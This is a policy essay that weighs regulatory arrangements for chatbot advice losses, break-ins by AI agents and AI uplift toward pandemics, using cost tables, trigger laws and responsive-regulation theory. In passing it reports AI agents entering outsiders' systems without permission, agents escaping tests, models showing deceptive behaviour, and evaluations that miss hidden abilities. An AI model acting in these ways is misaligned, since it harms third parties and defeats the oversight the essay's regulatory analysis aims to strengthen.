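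The best evidence for a low estimate is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date. Someone who still gives the trial a lot of weight might put AI's contribution at 0.05% a year.

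Righetti's figures imply an average of about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that the US government generally values a life at $10m when it sets safety rules. At that value, the average loss is about $13,000bn per epidemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were optimistic about prevention. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza, they put the risk at 1.25% a year. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier developers kept their weights closed and stopped jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase, although the screening requirement isn't AI regulation.

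A real law would achieve less, because companies already use some safeguards and developers abroad may publish their weights anyway. We assume that a public rule on safeguards and DNA orders would prevent 30% of the extra harm for $1bn a year. Adding prior approval for publishing weights would raise this to 50%, but the total cost would rise to $11bn a year because people would lose some of the benefits of open models. We also assume that licensed verifiers would prevent 15% for $0.3bn a year, and liability 1% for $0.1bn.

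### Who leads at each estimate

The table shows each arrangement's yearly gain over company policy alone, after costs. Where every arrangement makes a loss, the choice is to let companies lead.

| Harm and arrangement | Share prevented | Yearly cost | Break-even | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot advice** | | | | **0.1%: liability leads** | **1%: liability leads** | **3%: liability leads** |
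| Liability | 40% | $15m | 0.08% | $5m | $185m | $585m |
| Licensed verifiers | 50% | $200m | 0.8% | −$175m | $50m | $550m |
| Public rule | 60% | $400m | 1.3% | −$370m | −$100m | $500m |
| Prior approval | 65% | $2bn | 6.2% | −$2.0bn | −$1.7bn | −$1.0bn |
| **Break-ins by agents** | | | | **1%: companies lead** | **10%: public rule leads** | **40%: public rule leads** |
| Liability | 10% | $20m | 2% | −$10m | $80m | $380m |
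| Licensed verifiers | 30% | $100m | 3.3% | −$70m | $200m | $1.1bn |
| Public rule | 50% | $100m | 2% | −$50m | $400m | $1.9bn |
| Prior approval | 55% | $2bn | 36% | −$1.9bn | −$1.5bn | $0.2bn |
| **Help with a pandemic** | | | | **0.05%: public rule leads** | **0.5%: prior approval leads** | **1.2%: prior approval leads** |
| Liability | 1% | $0.1bn | 0.08% | −$0.04bn | $0.6bn | $1.5bn |
| Licensed verifiers | 15% | $0.3bn | 0.015% | $0.7bn | $9.5bn | $23.1bn |
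| Public rule | 30% | $1bn | 0.026% | $0.95bn | $18.5bn | $45.8bn |
| Prior approval for weights | 50% | $11bn | 0.17% | −$7.8bn | $21.5bn | $67.0bn |

For chatbot advice, liability is the best choice across the whole range of estimates. Licensed verifiers would overtake it only if more than about 3.7% of conversations went wrong. The result depends most on the assumed average loss of $50. At the middle estimate, verifiers would be best if the average loss were between $185 and $200, and a public rule would be best if it were above $200. A chatbot that advises people on mortgages or medicines could easily cost them that much, so a government shouldn't treat it like one that answers questions about parcels.

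For break-ins, a public rule is the best choice whenever the yearly chance is above 2%. For a government that still believes the low estimate, leaving the matter to companies is best unless the rule costs less than $50m, which is possible because only a few developers run such tests. At the middle estimate, the choice depends most on how much of the harm the rule prevents. If it prevents less than 30%, licensed verifiers do better. This could happen if agents keep finding routes that no rule covers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Prior approval is never the best choice, because it costs twenty times as much as the rule and prevents very little more.

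Some form of public regulation is best at all three estimates of pandemic risk, but how strict it should be depends on the estimate. Requiring approval before model weights are released becomes better than the public rule when the risk exceeds about 0.38% a year. At the middle estimate, prior approval is better only if it prevents at least an extra 15% of the harm, which it might not do if foreign developers publish equally capable models. The number of deaths affects the choice even more. If the typical epidemic killed 100,000 people instead of 1.3 million, leaving governance to companies would be best at the low estimate, and the public rule would be best at the other two.

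Someone who thinks AI adds nothing to pandemic risk should reject all four arrangements. But they would have to be very confident, because in this example even a 0.02% chance a year is enough to justify licensed verifiers.

### Laws that wait for a condition

These answers will go out of date as models and safeguards change. A legislature can prepare by passing a law now that takes effect only if a measured condition, or trigger, is met. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, by a Penn State law professor in the Financial Times, recommends such laws for AI and points out that American states have already passed trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Courts could settle disputes about whether the condition had been met.

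AI companies have made similar promises to themselves. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example in which the trigger is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this ability would have to make sure that users couldn't get such help from it and that terrorists couldn't steal its weights. Until it could do both, it would not release the model or even store it. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

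A conditional promise can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect protection soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to do little more than run some tests. Karnofsky thinks regulation will eventually have to back these promises. He also considers them a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which suggests a trigger for chatbots should be based on losses that have already happened rather than on a dangerous ability.

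A trigger can also depend on the cost of obeying the law. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that some rules start only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Their sample law would punish anyone who exported without permission the weights of a model that made a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every company.

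This would protect small developers, who can't afford months of work by human experts. It would also give companies a reason to build the test, because a law would already be in place to create a market for it. But O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the dangerous ability could appear before the test exists. Their accuracy condition makes this more likely. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss, and by the time that many existed, the law would be far too late.

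The European Union recently rejected a conditional start for its postponed rules on high-risk AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the rules to start after it had confirmed that technical standards were available. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that fixed dates give businesses more certainty, but that the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready. Any trigger involves this trade-off, because a date is easier to plan for than a condition.

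### From self-regulation to command

A government can also announce a series of steps in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, suggest four for a whole industry:

1. Companies regulate themselves.
2. Each company writes its own rules, but a public body has to approve them, and the state steps in when the company fails to enforce them. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "enforced self-regulation".
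3. The government writes the rules, and officials decide whether to punish a breach.
4. Punishment for a breach becomes automatic.

*Responsive Regulation* draws the steps of regulation as a pyramid because most regulation should stay at the bottom if companies believe that the government will move to stricter steps when it has to. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to the second step, where an official has to approve a company's safety plan. California's SB 53 stops short of that step because it doesn't require approval.

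If proper self-regulation costs an industry $50m a year and command regulation would cost it $200m, companies have a financial reason to behave only if they think cheating has more than a 25% chance of leading to command regulation. The industry association then has a reason to discipline members whose cheating could bring stricter rules on everyone.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain why regulators need a range of sanctions, from mild to severe. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever do so, because the punishment is too severe for most offences, and broadcasters know this. An AI agency that could only block a model might have the same problem once millions of people depended on that model, so it would also need warnings, fines and orders to fix particular faults. If penalties rise with each refusal, companies also gain less by dragging out negotiations.

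The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, as the theory predicts. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data couldn't show whether those agencies achieved more than others. The threat also has to be believable, and Congress doesn't pose much of a threat because it has passed none of its major AI proposals.

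Braithwaite has since described a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail. That suits chatbot advice, where a failure costs customers some money and the regulator can learn from it. For break-ins, the events of 2026 can reasonably count as the failure of the first step. The presumption doesn't suit pandemics, because the government has to act on a warning sign rather than wait for a pandemic to show that self-regulation has failed.

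Schuett and colleagues also expect AI regulation to move from broad principles to more specific rules, but their reason is that regulators will learn which safety practices work. A government can therefore have good reason to move to the next step even if no company has misbehaved.

### A trigger for each harm

The triggers below assume that the government starts with liability for chatbots and a public rule for the other two harms. A government that accepts the middle estimate of pandemic risk would start by requiring approval to publish weights, and would need only the last row of that column.

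| | Chatbot advice | Break-ins by agents | Help with a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Customers' average loss per conversation | Times a developer's agents enter outsiders' systems without permission | Novices' success at laboratory tasks, with and without AI |
| Who measures | A consumer agency whose staff pose as customers | A public agency with access to developers' records and victims' reports | An independent laboratory that a public agency chooses and pays |
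| Threshold | More than $2 in two years running | Three in a year, or one that an outsider discovers first | Three times as many succeed with AI |
| What follows | Companies must test their chatbots to a public standard | The developer needs approval before each further hacking test | Developers need approval to publish the weights of equally capable models |
| When it lapses | Automatically, after two years below $1 | After a year without another entry, confirmed by unannounced checks | Only if the agency decides so after a new trial |

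The $2 threshold comes from the earlier example. If 1% of conversations go wrong and each of those causes a $50 loss, the average loss is $0.50 per conversation, and the public rule becomes the best arrangement at $2. The agency can measure the error rate cheaply. If it asks 10,000 test questions and the true rate is 1%, its estimate will be within 0.2 percentage points of that rate about 95% of the time.

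For break-ins, a threshold of three a year separates careful developers from careless ones fairly well. If a developer's agents break into outsiders' systems once a year on average, the chance of three or more break-ins in a given year is only 8%. If they average four a year, the chance is 76%. But a simple count would punish developers that search their records thoroughly, so a single break-in that an outsider discovers first is also enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins in the summer of 2026, so it would probably have crossed the threshold.

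The pandemic trigger is a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk of a major outbreak if 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. This increase of 0.4 points is just above the 0.38% at which prior approval becomes better than the public rule in the table. A fivefold difference would therefore justify prior approval, but a trial takes months and models improve in the meantime. Setting the threshold at a threefold difference allows for this improvement by leaving what Karnofsky calls a "buffer".

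The trial would also have to be bigger. With 153 participants, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. About 280 participants would raise that chance to 80%.

The triggers lapse in different ways because lapsing too soon has different consequences. If the chatbot rule lapses too soon, the government can bring it back, though customers lose some money in the meantime. If the approval requirement for weights lapsed automatically, a developer could publish a dangerous model the next day, and nobody could recall it.

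### How triggers fail

A trigger is weak if the company it would restrict does the measuring. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a forum post, points out that under current American and European laws, developers write their own test protocols and run their own evaluations. They can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything because, as Karnofsky explains, a model can seem to lack an ability until testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it better tools. A company that would lose money from a high score has little reason to try these methods.

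*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* calls for rigorous outside checks of developers' safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. The same access would let outsiders measure a trigger properly. Whoever measures it needs a precise definition. LawAI, a legal research group, says a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable.

Models can also cross a threshold years before experts expect. Most experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. A law triggered by this test would have taken effect about five years earlier than they expected, while one triggered by the laboratory trial would not have taken effect in 2025. The written test is quicker and cheaper, but the trial better reflects the real danger. A government could use both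 by requiring a trial within a few months of a high test score.

American bank regulation relies on a measure that often moves too slowly. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases in which regulators could choose how to respond to a bank's problems, and concluded that they should have been more forceful in 37. Congress then passed a law that requires increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. But capital often falls only after a bank's other problems are well advanced. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, at a cost of almost $60bn to the deposit insurance fund. After two large banks failed in 2023, GAO again said that regulators needed earlier warning signs.

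For AI, counting deaths or large losses would be like watching a bank's capital. Near misses, such as agents that escape from a test without doing damage, give an earlier warning. The response also has to be ready before it is needed. Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months if lawmakers began only after a model had crossed a threshold, but it also considered it too early to write particular thresholds into law. A legislature could address both concerns by passing the response now and letting an agency revise the threshold.

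Officials may also ignore a trigger. By law, the trustees of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, issue a warning when it draws too heavily on general taxation. The president must then propose a law, and Congress must consider it quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* reports that the trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2021. The warnings led to one presidential proposal and no legislation. In June 2026, AARP (2026) reported a warning for the ninth year in a row.

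People can ignore informal triggers even more easily, because their idea of what is alarming changes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another forum post, describes promises someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. The author could be wrong about what people would have promised, but a written threshold would at least have settled whether anyone had broken a promise.

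The Medicare trigger is easy to ignore because nothing changes unless the president and Congress act. An AI trigger should instead bring the stricter rule into force on a fixed date after the measurement unless the legislature votes to stop it. The agency could still block the stricter rule by never taking the measurement, so the law should also set a deadline for each measurement and bring the rule into force if the agency misses it.
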